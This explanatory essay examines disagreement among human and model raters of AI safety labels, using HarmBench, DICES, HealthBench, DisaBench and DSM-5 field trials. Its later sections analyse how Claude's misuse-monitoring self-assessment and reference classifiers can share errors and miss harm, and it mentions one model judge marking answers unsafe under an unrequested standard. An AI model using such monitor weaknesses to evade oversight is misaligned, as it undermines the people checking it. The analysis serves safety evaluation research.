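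The same kappa means different things under the two approaches. In a descriptive project, the company's 0.54 would measure how far people's opinions diverge, not whether the labels are good. Surveying a narrower set of people would be the easiest way to raise it, but doing so would make the survey worse. In a prescriptive project, 0.54 means that either the raters misapplied the rule or the rule is incomplete, and someone should find out which.

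The company wrote a guideline, so its project is nominally prescriptive. But if the guideline is only a sentence long, the raters were probably giving their own opinions, even though nobody intended that. Röttger and colleagues argue that such data neither captures the range of opinion properly nor encodes one policy consistently.

### How far a detailed guideline goes

Berlin and Swanda have taken the prescriptive approach about as far as anyone. Four people labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with the full guideline for each category in front of them. The researchers then compared how three of these people and three models given the same guidelines (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) judged whether the user intended harm.

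| Category | Three humans unanimous | Three models unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Non-violent crime | 69.9% | 91.6% |
| Hate speech | 97.7% | 98.7% |

For harassment, the models' advantage is about two conversations. For non-violent crime it is large, but most of it may come from a single rule. The guideline counts piracy as a crime, yet three of the four people did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted movie for free. Berlin and Swanda report 100 similar cases, and the three humans were divided on only about 118 conversations in the whole category. A few minutes of training on piracy might have closed most of the gap.

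Two of the four raters did not flag a request for a racist note to a Jewish classmate as harassment, probably because they had labeled it hate speech and forgot that both labels could apply. Three did not flag a request for an article minimizing the death toll of the Armenian genocide. This disagreement arose because the guideline had no rule on genocide denial.

Longer definitions also helped on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 24 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition of harassment, but in only one of every 1,000 when given the full document. That is a real improvement even though harassment was rare, with only about 9 in 1,000 conversations suspected of it.

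Agreement of this kind shows that a rule is clear, but a clear rule can still be wrong. The first version of the harassment guideline excluded political criticism of public figures, and labels based on it missed 65 percent of what the human raters called harassment. The 26 misses included 17 requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians and six requests with generic targets, such as bullying "a child". All four humans had flagged these 23 requests, so a panel of models that applied the rule faithfully would have agreed unanimously on labels that every human rater considered wrong. Later revisions cut the miss rate to 48 percent.

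Even 300 lines of rules left some judgment calls. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the 191 disagreements that remained among the three leading models on WildChat. In most of the sampled cases, each model cited a different provision of the guideline. A person could choose between the provisions only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the guideline didn't specify.

### Working out which rule a rater followed

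Asking raters to explain each label is slow, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters instead record only the guideline they relied on for each item. If two raters who disagree cite different guidelines, those guidelines probably conflict. If neither can cite one, the guidelines probably have a gap.

Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. They first reduce each conversation to a checklist of facts, such as whether it mentions a weapon or whether the chatbot changes the subject. For each rater, they then fit a short set of rules of the form "unsafe if these two features occur together" that predicts the rater's labels. Comparing these rules with ones fitted to experts' labels shows where the rater's standard differs from the experts'.

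As a check, one model rater was instructed to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. For five ordinary model raters, the method predicted 71 to 83 percent of unseen labels on conversations about drugs and weapons.

They then applied it to DICES-350, 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each of 123 raters had judged the safety of the chatbot's response. Some flagged a conversation whenever the user was offensive, even if the chatbot had responded safely. These raters had misunderstood the task, and a relabelling test could miss this because they would make the same mistake every time. A few practice items with obvious answers would reveal it.

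Other raters flagged the chatbot for changing the subject instead of refusing, or for asking a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called these responses safe, but the instructions did not clearly cover them. A developer could ask whoever writes the guideline whether each kind of response should count as safe.

The method is better at finding such questions than at proving what anyone believes, because it mispredicts around a fifth of labels and, with only 350 conversations, some of the fitted rules will be coincidences.

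### Missing context, and what remains unexplained

The best evidence on context comes from medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 yes-or-no judgments from HealthBench, a large dataset for evaluating chatbots' answers to health questions. In each judgment, one of 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a stated criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

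Physician identity accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in the labels, which means that few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent was unexplained, and accounting for medical specialty or the dataset's topic labels did not reduce it much.

The 81.8 percent figure overstates the disagreement, however. The statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the figure also includes ordinary differences between good and bad answers. When two physicians judge each case, the variance due to split judgments is half the split rate, or about 0.11 of a total variance of 0.18. Splits therefore account for roughly 60 percent of the total, and more than 20 points of the unexplained share come from differences between answers on which the two physicians agreed. When the researchers analyzed disagreement directly, the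 criterion explained no more than 7 percent of it.

One factor did stand out. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Kind of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians can evidently handle difficult medical questions when they know the facts of the case. This is encouraging for the company, which can easily show its raters the whole conversation. But the tags explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and nobody supplied the missing facts and asked the physicians to label the cases again. That experiment would show how many of the disagreements context can resolve.

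The share of disagreement caused by slips is also unknown, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline case twice gave the same diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, a good part of the unexplained disagreement would come from individual physicians judging the same case differently at different times.

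### Raters with different lives

DICES was built to study differences between groups of raters. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the experts' labels for DICES-350 with the majority vote of the 104 raters left after excluding 19 whose work looked unreliable. The two differed on 34 percent of conversations. On 30 percent of all conversations the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and on 4 percent the reverse.

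Some of this gap arose because the experts knew company policy and the crowd did not. The experts flagged a cheerful exchange about fireworks because it concerned regulated goods, although American firework laws vary by state. Other items divided the crowd. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied with enthusiasm. This was called unsafe by 71 percent of Black raters, 70 percent of Latino raters, 59 percent of Asian raters and 44 percent of White raters, so a majority vote among White raters alone would have labelled it safe.

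Average differences between groups are much smaller. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to images with a dataset called DIVE, in which 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity rated 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. Overall reliability was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had favored images that divided earlier raters. If two groups did not differ, the probability that a rater from one gave a higher score than a rater from the other would be 0.50. When people judged how harmful they personally found an image, this probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters and 0.55 for women compared with men.

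Demographic categories seem to miss most of the differences between raters. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27 percent. One prompt that divided raters asked which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents.

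Yet the raters did have lasting individual standards. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the group's average rating from earlier averages gave an error of 0.25. Some of this predictability may come from how people use the scale, since some avoid the extremes. *Who and What?* (2026) also reports that raters' attitudes to a particular post predicted their toxicity labels more consistently than their demographics did. This result is less impressive because one of those attitudes was whether the post should be removed, which overlaps with judging it toxic.

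Raters' nationality also helps predict their judgments of harm. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of them, cultural background predicted ratings even after accounting for demographics. They then sorted countries into four groups by their values and found that about 10 percent of items would probably be considered unsafe by only one group. In one case, all five raters from a more traditional group of countries objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, while none of eight raters from secular countries did.

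The 10 percent is a rough figure. It falls to about 3 percent under a stricter threshold, and a group could qualify with as few as three raters per item, so some of these items will be due to chance. Still, raters recruited from one country can agree closely and miss harms that people elsewhere would notice, so a high kappa may only mean that the raters are alike.

### Do model raters solve the problem?

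Replacing the company's two raters with a panel of models might not solve the whole problem, even though models are cheap, do not tire and can reread a 300-line guideline for every item.

Models given vague instructions disagree much as people do. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons without a detailed guideline, and pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 percent of the items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that one model, Haiku, marked most answers in one category unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice in regulated fields. Other models did not apply this standard.

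Agreement between models raises a different problem, because they may be making the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges err on the same items, and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five smaller models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges, had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors on a general benchmark, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote chose the right response 68 percent of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71 percent.

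"Right" here means matching the dataset's labels, so some of the shared errors may be correct answers with wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the labels in their main test hardly changed the correlation. Systematic labeling errors would be harder to rule out.

Berlin and Swanda insist on models from different vendors because models from the same family share biases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this, reporting higher correlations between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, though, changing vendors made almost no difference. On the general benchmark, the correlation was 0.42 between vendors and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. Adding weaker models helped more. On the safety data, six leading models were equivalent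 to about two independent judges. Adding five small models raised this to about three and increased the accuracy of the majority vote from 67 to 71 percent.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even general language models and models built specifically for judging shared errors. It lists four possible reasons: overly literal reading, unstated conventions, similar training, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers. The data were not sufficient to tell these apart.

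Models are also poor substitutes for people from particular backgrounds. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict how each cultural group in the study would judge an item. On the one dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models did not reliably beat a rule that labels every item unsafe. They were more useful for finding items likely to divide the groups, which a developer could then send to human raters.

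The company could sensibly use models to look for holes in its guideline, since the text needs work wherever two models cite different clauses. But agreement among models wouldn't settle whether the answer to the 16-year-old is harmful. Three models might all call it safe because they learned the same view of a chatbot's responsibilities to a teenager, and that would give the 11 people who called it harmful no reason to change their minds.

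## What disagreement does to a classifier's test results

The company still needs reference labels to test its filter. If every output really is either harmful or safe, one of the two raters was wrong about each of the 60 outputs they disagreed on, and both may have been wrong about some of the other 940. The company cannot work out the raters' error rate from the table of four counts, and without that rate it cannot work out the filter's.

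### Two worlds that fit the same labels

Suppose a share π of the outputs is harmful. Each rater flags a share s of the harmful outputs (the catch rate) and a share f of the safe ones (the false-alarm rate). To keep the algebra short, assume both raters have the same two rates and make errors independently, so one rater's mistake on an output doesn't change the chance that the other gets it wrong too.

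Each rater flagged 70 of the 1,000 outputs. Those flags are a mixture of harm caught and safe outputs wrongly flagged:

πs + (1 − π)f = 0.07

Both raters flagged 40 outputs. With independent errors, the chance that both flag a harmful output is s², and the chance that both flag a safe one is f²:

πs² + (1 − π)f² = 0.04

The rest of the table follows from these two numbers, which leaves two equations for three unknowns. Subtracting the square of the first equation from the second gives

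π(1 − π)(s − f)² = 0.04 − 0.0049 = 0.0351

After choosing a prevalence π, a reader can solve for s − f and then find f from the first equation, which rearranges to f = 0.07 − π(s − f).

In world A, 5 percent of outputs are harmful. Then s − f is √(0.0351 / 0.0475), or 0.860, so f is 0.027 and s is 0.887. In world B, 10 percent are harmful. Then s − f is √(0.0351 / 0.09), or 0.624, so f is 0.008 and s is 0.632.

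| Per 1,000 outputs | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 50 | 100 |
| Raters' catch rate | 89% | 63% |
| Raters' false-alarm rate | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Harmful outputs among the 60 splits | 10 | 47 |
| Harmful outputs that both raters missed | fewer than 1 | 14 |

Both scenarios fit the company's table exactly, and so does any prevalence between about 4 and 12 percent. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of the 0.07 and the 0.04 but would not show which scenario is true. The problem gets worse if the raters differ in skill, because there are then five unknowns and only three independent counts.

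The revised guideline should lead raters to flag fewer outputs in world A, where most of the splits are false alarms, and more in world B, where most are harmful outputs that one rater missed.

### How a perfect filter would score

Suppose a filter flags every harmful output and nothing else, and is scored against one rater's labels. Its measured precision is the percentage of its flags that match the rater's, which equals the rater's catch rate: 89 percent in world A and 63 percent in world B. Its measured recall is the percentage of the rater's 70 flags that fall on harmful outputs. In world A the rater caught 44 of the 50 harmful outputs, so recall is 44 out of 70, or 63 percent. In world B the rater caught 63 of the 100, so recall is 63 out of 70, or 90 percent.

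The company could combine the two raters' labels in other ways, and the perfect filter would get a different score each time.

| Reference label | World A: precision, recall | World B: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 89%, 63% | 63%, 90% |
| Harmful if both raters say so | 79%, 98% | 40%, 100% |
| Harmful if either rater says so | 99%, 49% | 86%, 86% |
| Only the 940 agreed outputs | 98%, 98% | 75%, 100% |

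None of these figures measures the performance of the filter, which never makes a mistake. This makes a real test result hard to interpret. Suppose the company's filter flags 100 outputs, and one rater flagged 63 of them. The filter could be perfect in world B, but in world A at least half of its flags are wrong, because only 50 outputs are harmful.

Dropping the items on which the raters disagreed, as in the last row, is a common shortcut, and it works well in world A. But in world B, a quarter of the perfect filter's flags still look like false alarms, because the 14 harmful outputs that both raters missed stay in the test set labeled "safe".

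### What a third rater adds

Three raters can produce eight patterns of labels on an output. The eight counts must add up to the total, so only seven can vary independently. There are also seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's catch rate and false-alarm rate. The equations have a single solution, apart from one that swaps the two labels and makes the raters worse than chance.

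The company could cheaply tell world A from world B by having a third rater of the same skill label only the 60 split outputs. The new rater would flag about 10 of them in world A and about 30 in world B.

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard way of doing this for any number of raters, using doctors' gradings of patients' fitness for an anaesthetic. Their latent-class model treats the true label as a hidden variable and estimates it together with each rater's error rates. It first takes the share of raters who flagged an output as the probability that the output is harmful. From these probabilities, it estimates the prevalence of harmful outputs and each rater's catch and false-alarm rates. It then uses those rates to recompute each output's probability, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

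The result can differ a lot from a majority vote. If only one of three raters flags an output, a majority vote labels it safe. In world A that label is almost certainly right, because the chance that the output is harmful is about 2 percent. In world B the chance is about 56 percent, because raters miss so many harmful outputs that one flag is better evidence than two safe ratings. A majority vote of three raters in world B would label about 70 outputs harmful when 100 are, so a company that paid for the third rater and then counted votes would waste much of what it had bought.

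The filter could in principle serve as the third rater, without further human labelling, if its errors are independent of the other two raters' errors. They won't be if these two raters also labelled its training data, because the filter will have learned some of their mistakes.

### Shared errors, and outputs with no true label

The method's weak point is its assumption that raters make errors independently, because raters who work from the same guideline share its gaps. If the guideline never mentions advice that discourages someone from seeking help, three raters may all pass such advice, and the model will then assign a high probability that it is safe. Adding raters from the same pool doesn't help. For example, a model fitted only to the crowd's labels in the DICES study could not recover the company policy that led the experts to flag some of what the crowd passed.

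With three raters, the model can't detect correlated errors either, because its seven unknowns can fit almost any seven counts. A fourth rater allows a check, because there are then nine unknowns and 15 free counts, and a poor fit suggests that some errors are correlated. The check still can't detect an error that every rater makes.

Contested items cause a different failure. In a hypothetical world C, 10 outputs are plainly harmful, 870 are plainly safe, and 120 divide careful people exactly in half. Two raters would both flag the 10 harmful outputs and, by chance, 30 of the 120 contested ones. They would disagree on 60 and both pass the other 30. The result matches the company's table, with 40 outputs flagged by both raters, 30 flagged only by the first, 30 flagged only by the second, and 900 passed by both.

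Adding a third rater does not distinguish world C from world B. The new rater would flag 30 of the 60 splits in world C and 29.5 in world B, and the other counts are nearly as close. A latent-class model fitted to world C would estimate that prevalence is 10 percent and that each rater misses 37 percent of the harm. The company would then look for better raters, even though the existing ones had not overlooked anything.

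Relabelling can distinguish the two worlds only if the misses in world B are slips. If raters consistently misread the guideline, someone with authority over it has to decide whether they are mistaken or divided.

The filter's error rate on the 120 contested outputs is undefined, rather than merely unknown. Measured against one rater's labels, a filter that flags only the 10 plain cases would score 100 percent precision and 14 percent recall. A filter that flags all 130 would score 54 percent precision and 100 percent recall, and choosing between the two is a policy decision.

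### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A classifier can agree with a person more than people agree with each other, contrary to a common belief in machine learning. The company's kappa of 0.54 therefore doesn't by itself limit its filter to mediocre performance. Low agreement is a reason to give up on the test, but not necessarily on the classifier.

A filter can agree with a rater more than two raters agree with each other. The perfect filter's kappa with one rater is 0.72 in both world A and world B. Both raters' mistakes lower their agreement with each other, but only one rater's mistakes lower that rater's agreement with a perfect filter. A filter can have this advantage even when there is no true label. If 70 percent of people find an output harmful, two people picked at random will agree about it 58 percent of the time, but a filter that goes with the majority will agree with a random person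 70 percent of the time.

Russell Richie, Sachin Grover and Fuchiang Tsui reached the same conclusion in a 2022 paper, *Inter-annotator Agreement Is Not the Ceiling of Machine Learning Performance*. They simulated raters who made random errors and followed different rules, then trained models on the resulting labels. The models could agree with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other, especially when the raters were noisy, provided that the model's form suited the task. Developers can't guarantee a suitable model the way a simulation can.

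In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) report a case with real safety labels. They took prompts from an existing dataset and kept those that a preliminary classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, which favoured difficult prompts. Raters wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve, then labelled the prompt. On the prompts that more than one person labelled, kappa was 0.55, almost the same as the company's.

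Training on just 1,275 of these prompts still helped. The tests measured F1 on five outside benchmarks. F1 combines precision and recall on the harmful class into a single score, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained on these labels | 0.749 |
| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | 0.792 |
| After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels | 0.818 |
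| After reinforcement learning that also rewarded a faithful account of the user's intent | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained on these labels | 0.815 |
| Best dedicated safety classifier in the comparison | 0.809 |

A kappa of 0.55 did not make the labels useless for training, presumably because unsystematic errors partly cancel out over many examples. The study can't show how much the disagreement hurt performance, since nobody trained the same model on cleaner labels. Some of the gain came from the written intents, not the harm labels. Ordinary fine-tuning of a different starting model, Gemma-3-12B, raised the average only from 0.802 to 0.808.

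Labels that are good enough for training may still be too poor for testing, because errors that cancel out in training still distort a test score. The perfect filter in either world would have an F1 of about 0.74 against one rater. A filter trained to imitate that rater, mistakes included, could score higher, so exceeding the raters' agreement with each other does not prove that a filter is accurate. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, Gemini agreed with the first rater more closely than the second rater did. Gemini may have been more accurate than the second rater, or it may only have flagged content as readily as the first.

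The choice of raters also affects the score. Ferrao and colleagues found that their raters' labels matched the original dataset's on only 72 percent of the prompts. Fine-tuning raised the Llama model's score from 0.516 to 0.664 on a benchmark of real user conversations but lowered it from 0.761 to 0.728 on a benchmark from OpenAI. Different definitions of harm in the two benchmarks would explain this, though the figures don't prove it.

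### Asking for every reasonable answer

The company's raters had to choose "harmful" or "safe" even when they thought either was defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this forced choice discards information that a test needs. They propose asking each rater for a "response set", which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

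Suppose that 100 people rate an output and 60 choose "harmful". In one case, 60 people think only "harmful" is right and 40 think only "safe" is. In another, 30 think only "harmful" is right, 10 think only "safe" is, and the other 60 would accept either and pick at random. Both cases can produce the same forced choices, but 60 people would accept "harmful" in the first and 90 would in the second. A company that wants to block whatever most people could reasonably call harmful would treat the second output as a clear case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out which labels raters would accept from their forced choices unless the task gives raters an answer for every combination of labels, such as a "maybe" that they must use whenever both labels are reasonable.

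Rater disagreement can affect which classifier a developer picks. When either label seems reasonable but raters must choose one, they may lean toward "safe" while a model leans toward "harmful", or the reverse. The usual test counts such differences as errors, so it can favor a model that leans the same way as the raters. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the model with the best agreement with forced choices could perform up to 31 percent worse than the one their own method chose.

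A draft paper compared eight models at rating toxicity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Mistral Small second to last when they were scored against forced choices, where each human rater picks a single label. When they were scored against response sets, where raters pick every label they consider reasonable, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's.

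That ranking needs some caution because the toxicity data came from an older collection of online comments whose raters had made only forced choices. An early draft of the study, with five models, therefore had to assume how many people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If that share was 20 percent or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the right choice after all. At 30 percent the usual method picked a clearly worse model, and at 40 percent a much worse one. Forced choice provably loses information, but how much it loses depends on how often raters see two reasonable answers, which a developer has to find out by asking them.

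In the same draft's simulations, one rating per item on a task with a "maybe" option was as good for choosing a model as three ratings per item without one. The company could give the 60 split outputs back to its raters with that option added. If both raters now choose "maybe" for an output, their original split was close to random, but if each still insists on one answer, they really do disagree.

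In the simulations, random rater error distorted estimates of how much content was toxic, but it usually affected the ranking of the models less. This is because inaccurate raters penalize every model in roughly the same way. A company that only wants to know whether its new filter beats the old one can use less accurate labels than a company that wants to publish an error rate, unless one of the filters was trained on the same raters' labels.

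### Settling the disputed items

Adjudication gives every disputed item a label, so the test set looks complete. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) of Microsoft show how much can depend on adjudication. They tested three chatbots for responses harmful to disabled people, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check on an egg. Two raters from a group of four with experience of disability judged each of 525 responses.

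The average kappa was 0.31, and the raters split on 143 responses. Agreement was lowest on whether a response expressed pity, with a kappa of 0.09. A fifth rater with expertise in red teaming (probing a model for failures) then decided the split cases and found 57 of them harmful.

| How the 143 disputed responses count | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Left out | 17.5% |
| All safe | 12.8% |
| As the fifth rater decided | 23.6% |
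| All harmful | 40.0% |

The rise from 17.5 to 23.6 percent occurs because disputed responses were more than twice as likely as agreed ones to receive a final label of "harmful". Leaving them out therefore removes the kind of response in which subtle harm is most common. In two categories, denial of rights and advice about a disabled person's identity, excluding them removes a third of the test.

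But the figure of 23.6 percent depends on one person. If the fifth rater had been a little stricter and flagged 80 of the disputed responses, the rate would have been 28 percent. Kim and colleagues recruited the first four raters because people with experience of a disability notice harms that others miss, and each of the four tended to give the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience. An adjudicator chosen for a different kind of expertise may well have applied a consistent standard, but that doesn't make it the right standard for judging pity.

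The true rate could exceed even the 40 percent, because the fifth rater never saw the responses that two raters had passed. If the four raters were interchangeable and their errors independent, the algebra of worlds A and B would allow any harm rate between about 10 and 55 percent. Those assumptions are crude for raters who differ this much, so the range only roughly indicates how little two labels per response can establish.

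The comparison between chatbots changed much less. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate and Phi-4 the lowest, whether the disputed responses were left out (25.8 and 10.1 percent) or adjudicated (32.0 and 16.0 percent). Someone choosing between these chatbots could therefore ignore the dispute, but it would affect a rule against releasing any chatbot that does harm more than 20 percent of the time. Grok-3 would pass at 17.1 percent with the disputed responses left out and fail at 22.9 percent with them adjudicated.

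### Testing against another model's labels

Some developers avoid human disagreement by using a stronger model's labels as the reference. A model can label millions of conversations, so the test produces precise figures. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", and the company's own misuse monitoring is a good recent case to apply that warning to.

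*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude judges whether the request was potentially harmful, identifies the type of harm and assigns a priority for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

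These figures measure how well self-assessment reproduces the stronger classifier's labels. That is useful to know, since self-assessment reuses work the model has already done and can run on every conversation. But the 78 percent score is self-assessment's true recall, the share of all harmful conversations it catches, only if the stronger classifier is always right. Suppose the stronger classifier's flags were all correct but covered only 80 percent of the harmful conversations. Self-assessment would still score 78 percent, but its true recall would be 62 percent if it missed all of the remaining harmful conversations and 82 percent if it caught them all.

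The false-positive rate has the same weakness in reverse. A harmful conversation that self-assessment catches and the stronger classifier misses counts as a false positive. This is a real possibility, because Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Those discoveries are better evidence of the method's value than the 78 percent figure, since they do not depend on the reference model's labels.

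The reference and the classifier may also share errors. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic trained Claude to assess conversations using examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. A later training stage rewarded priority scores close to that model's. If the reference classifier's judgments are similar to Mythos Preview's, Claude's test score partly measures how well it learned those judgments, including any that are wrong.

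凤凰网 also reports that recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16 percent for the smallest of four models to 96 percent for the largest. The obvious explanation is that larger models have better judgment, but some of the rise could come from their making the same mistakes as the reference, since there is evidence that more accurate models have more correlated errors.

A model's labels are not perfectly repeatable either. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how much model judges contradict themselves when they rate the same text again. A developer can easily check this by running the reference model twice. Differences in a classifier's score mean little if they are smaller than the difference between the two runs.

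A single wrong flag should rarely matter, because Anthropic's system groups each day's flags by organization, and accounts with repeated high-risk flags go to a safety team. Using the same judgments to block conversations immediately would be a harder test, and 凤凰网 reports that this cut attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent.

To find harm that both models miss, people have to read conversations that neither model flagged. If one in 10,000 of these conversations is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful conversation, and two reviewers might then disagree about whether it is harmful.

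## Psychiatric diagnoses: a case where low agreement blocked release

American psychiatrists faced a decision much like the company's when they revised the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the handbook US clinicians use to diagnose mental illness. Each diagnosis works like a labelling guideline, with a list of symptoms and a rule for how many a patient must have. Before publishing the fifth edition, DSM-5, in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association had clinicians try the draft criteria on real patients and measured how often they agreed. It then left out some diagnoses with very low agreement but kept depression, even though agreement on it was also low.

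### How the trials worked

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes how 279 clinicians at 11 academic centers interviewed 2,246 patients. More than 86 percent returned between four hours and two weeks later for a second interview with a different clinician. Neither clinician had met the patient before or knew what the other had decided. The clinicians had about four hours of training, roughly what any clinician could get after the DSM-5 was published, and they interviewed patients in their usual way before filling in a checklist of symptoms.

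Earlier trials had made agreement easier. Two clinicians often assessed the same interview, so they could not disagree because a patient described their symptoms differently from one interview to the next. Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability* reports that some trials also used patients who clearly had or clearly lacked a disorder, which left out the ambiguous cases where clinicians make the most mistakes. A developer would get similarly inflated agreement by having two people who wrote the guideline label textbook examples of harm. A useful test measures agreement among the people who will do the job, on ordinary traffic and after ordinary training.

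Rare disorders posed the same sampling problem as rare harms. For a disorder affecting 5 percent of a clinic's patients, estimating kappa with a standard error below 0.1 would have required a random sample of 560 people. The researchers instead oversampled patients likely to have each disorder, then reweighted the results to match the clinic's actual mix of patients. They also set aside any kappa with a 95 percent interval wider than 0.5. The company's kappa would meet that standard with 1,000 outputs but not with 100. Of the 60 planned tests, each of one diagnosis at one center, 10 had too few patients to estimate kappa and another 11 produced intervals that were too wide.

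### What the scores decided

Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report precise enough estimates for 23 diagnoses, counting two of them twice because separate trials covered adults and children. None reached 0.80, the cut-off for "excellent". Five were "very good" (0.60 to 0.79), nine "good" (0.40 to 0.59), six "questionable" (0.20 to 0.39) and three "unacceptable" (below 0.20). Post-traumatic stress disorder scored 0.67. The results at the bottom of the range led to different outcomes:

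| Diagnosis | Status before DSM-5 | Kappa | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | New proposal | −0.004 | Dropped as a diagnosis |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | Already in use | 0.20 | Kept |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder (children) | New proposal | 0.25 | Added |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | Already in use | 0.28 | Kept |

Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder was meant for people with some symptoms of both conditions but not enough for either diagnosis, and clinicians agreed on it no more often than by chance. Fox News' *Two proposed changes dropped from psychiatric guide* reported in May 2012 that the association had moved it to a section for ideas without enough evidence, after poor field tests and public comments. One psychiatrist told the outlet that the diagnosis could lead to overdiagnosis. Low agreement was therefore one reason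 for the decision, but not the only argument against the diagnosis.

The association said it had substantially revised or withdrawn all three "unacceptable" diagnoses. *You Can't Turn a Sow's Ear Into a Silk Purse*, a hostile commentary in Psychiatric Times, complains that the association also cancelled a quality-control stage that might have fixed the problems. A rewritten guideline needs a new agreement test, because the old kappa applies only to the old wording and the new wording may be no better.

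The association also kept attenuated psychosis syndrome, a diagnosis proposed for people who might be developing psychosis, out of the main text. The official reason, *Values and DSM-5* reports, was that the trials had recruited too few patients to measure agreement. The syndrome had a kappa of 0.46, but the interval ran from 0.001 to 0.81. Yet hoarding disorder, also new, was included with an interval of 0.17 to 0.83, which was too wide under the same rule. Regier and colleagues thought both diagnoses had substantial research behind them, so something other than the agreement data must explain why only one was included.

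### One diagnosis, two hospitals

Agreement on some diagnoses depended heavily on where the patients and clinicians were.

| Diagnosis | Highest center | Lowest center | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

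Agreement on mild neurocognitive disorder, a modest decline in memory or thinking, was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA. The pooled figure of 0.48 counts as "good", though neither center's result was close to it. Regier and colleagues attached a warning to all four pooled figures.

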